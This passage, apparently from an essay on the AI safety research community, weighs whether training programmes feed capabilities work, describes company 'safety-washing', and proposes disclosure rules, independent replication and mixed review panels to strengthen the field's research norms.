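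Her second point is stronger than the first. Nobody can say when these companies, or others like them, would have appeared without the movement, so the history could support either conclusion. The effect of additional fellows is easier to estimate. Another reader assumed there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 people making AI more capable. If nine more MATS alumni split eight to one between safety and capabilities, as earlier ones have, they would increase the safety workforce by 0.8% and the capabilities workforce by 0.01%. The programme would then do net harm only if a given percentage increase in capabilities work did more than 80 times as much harm as the same percentage increase in safety work did good.

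This calculation's weak point is what it counts as "safety" work. Another commenter argued that making today's models behave reliably also makes them easier to sell, and that the methods may fail on much more capable systems. In that case, someone with a safety job title could be helping the company move faster. If half of the eight safety alumni were counted on the other side, the ratio would be four to five instead of eight to one. That would still pass a test based on percentages, but few donors would be satisfied with the result.

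Habryka suggested looking at incentives instead. He favours programmes that place people where they are rewarded mainly for helping others understand what is happening with AI, and distrusts those that place people where the incentives favour building more powerful systems. This is a useful test for organisers, but it probably leads them to undervalue company safety teams, which can repair safeguards in models that outsiders cannot access.

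Companies gain credibility as well as staff. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which a company warns that AI could be catastrophic and then presents its own safety research as a reason to trust the company to develop it. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar for publication than claims about its drawbacks. If outside researchers mainly hear results that pass such a review, a friendly workshop can give them a selective picture more effectively than a press release.

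In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a manager at a nonprofit raised a related worry, finding it "very problematic" that people trust companies' evidence because the companies employ the best scientists, even though the companies have commercial reasons to make their models look robust. Another interviewee wanted companies to behave more like universities when they do risky research.

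But contact also gives company staff someone outside to take a concern to, and advice like Rohin Shah's to theorists in London could save an outsider from wasting a year. On balance, meeting company researchers seems worth the risk. Depending on a company for money, mentors and permission to publish is more dangerous, because an organiser who does so may hesitate to invite the company's critics.

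### Written rules and outside checks

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for the field. Researchers would disclose funding and conflicts of interest, report failed experiments, and publish critics' reports beside their papers. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. If releasing details would be dangerous, they would state what they withheld, why, and how a reviewer could get access.

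In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine had a substantive discussion of their limitations. One person coded this small sample, and the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. Still, it is plausible that authors readily admit they might be wrong but nobody has much reason to check.

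A code alone would not change that, because the first laboratory to adopt it would publish more slowly and expose more failures than its rivals, a problem Navaie acknowledges. Funders could reduce the disadvantage by paying for replications, and coordinating bodies already have people who could do them. If SPAR reserved one in ten of its 130 spring projects for checking published results, it would produce up to 13 replications in a round. Newcomers would learn how experiments work, and authors who knew their results could be checked might take more care with the code for their experiments.

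Outside reviewers are most useful when they know something the community does not. A specialist in animal behaviour could raise useful doubts about a scheming experiment, and a statistician might question its choice of examples. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with mixed review panels. A workshop committee could do something similar with little effort by giving one seat to a person with no ties to its main funder or to a frontier company. That person would need a real vote on the programme, since an adviser whose advice is ignored only makes the event look more open.

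Disclosure takes even less effort. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper lists Google DeepMind among Kasirzadeh's affiliations, so readers can take that into account. Grantmakers and selection committees could publish their members' employers, major funders and past collaborations, and say who stepped aside from which decisions. Close friendships and relationships are harder to publish without invading people's privacy, but members can report them to a chair who keeps the details confidential. In such a small field, a long list of conflicts may be normal, but readers could still see when everyone on a committee has the same ones.

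Work on shared problems requires more from both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest, for example, studying how safeguards interfere with each other, because methods that reduce toxic language can make a model treat text about marginalised groups unfairly. They also found only six papers that engaged with both fields on the collective safety of many AI systems. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. Such projects give people a reason to cooperate even if they disagree about which risks matter most.

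Sharing a venue is not enough to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mostly recruited through a 2026 conference meant to unite the two fields. Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines, even in this sample of people likely to favour it. One interviewee thought the conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said the attempts to bridge the fields had not quite worked that year. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask how to create spaces that do not depend on any one side's funders. Splitting the costs and committee seats equally would be a start, though ethics groups with less money might need someone else to cover their half.

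Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. This supports opening public meetings more than it supports opening technical workshops, because a campaign benefits from numbers, while a discussion of how to verify which model a company is running benefits from people who can spot an error in the method. Organisers can still make small meetings less closed by publishing their selection criteria and reserving some places for a draw among qualified people no committee member knows. Even a few such places would let organisers find out whether their usual guest list was missing anyone.
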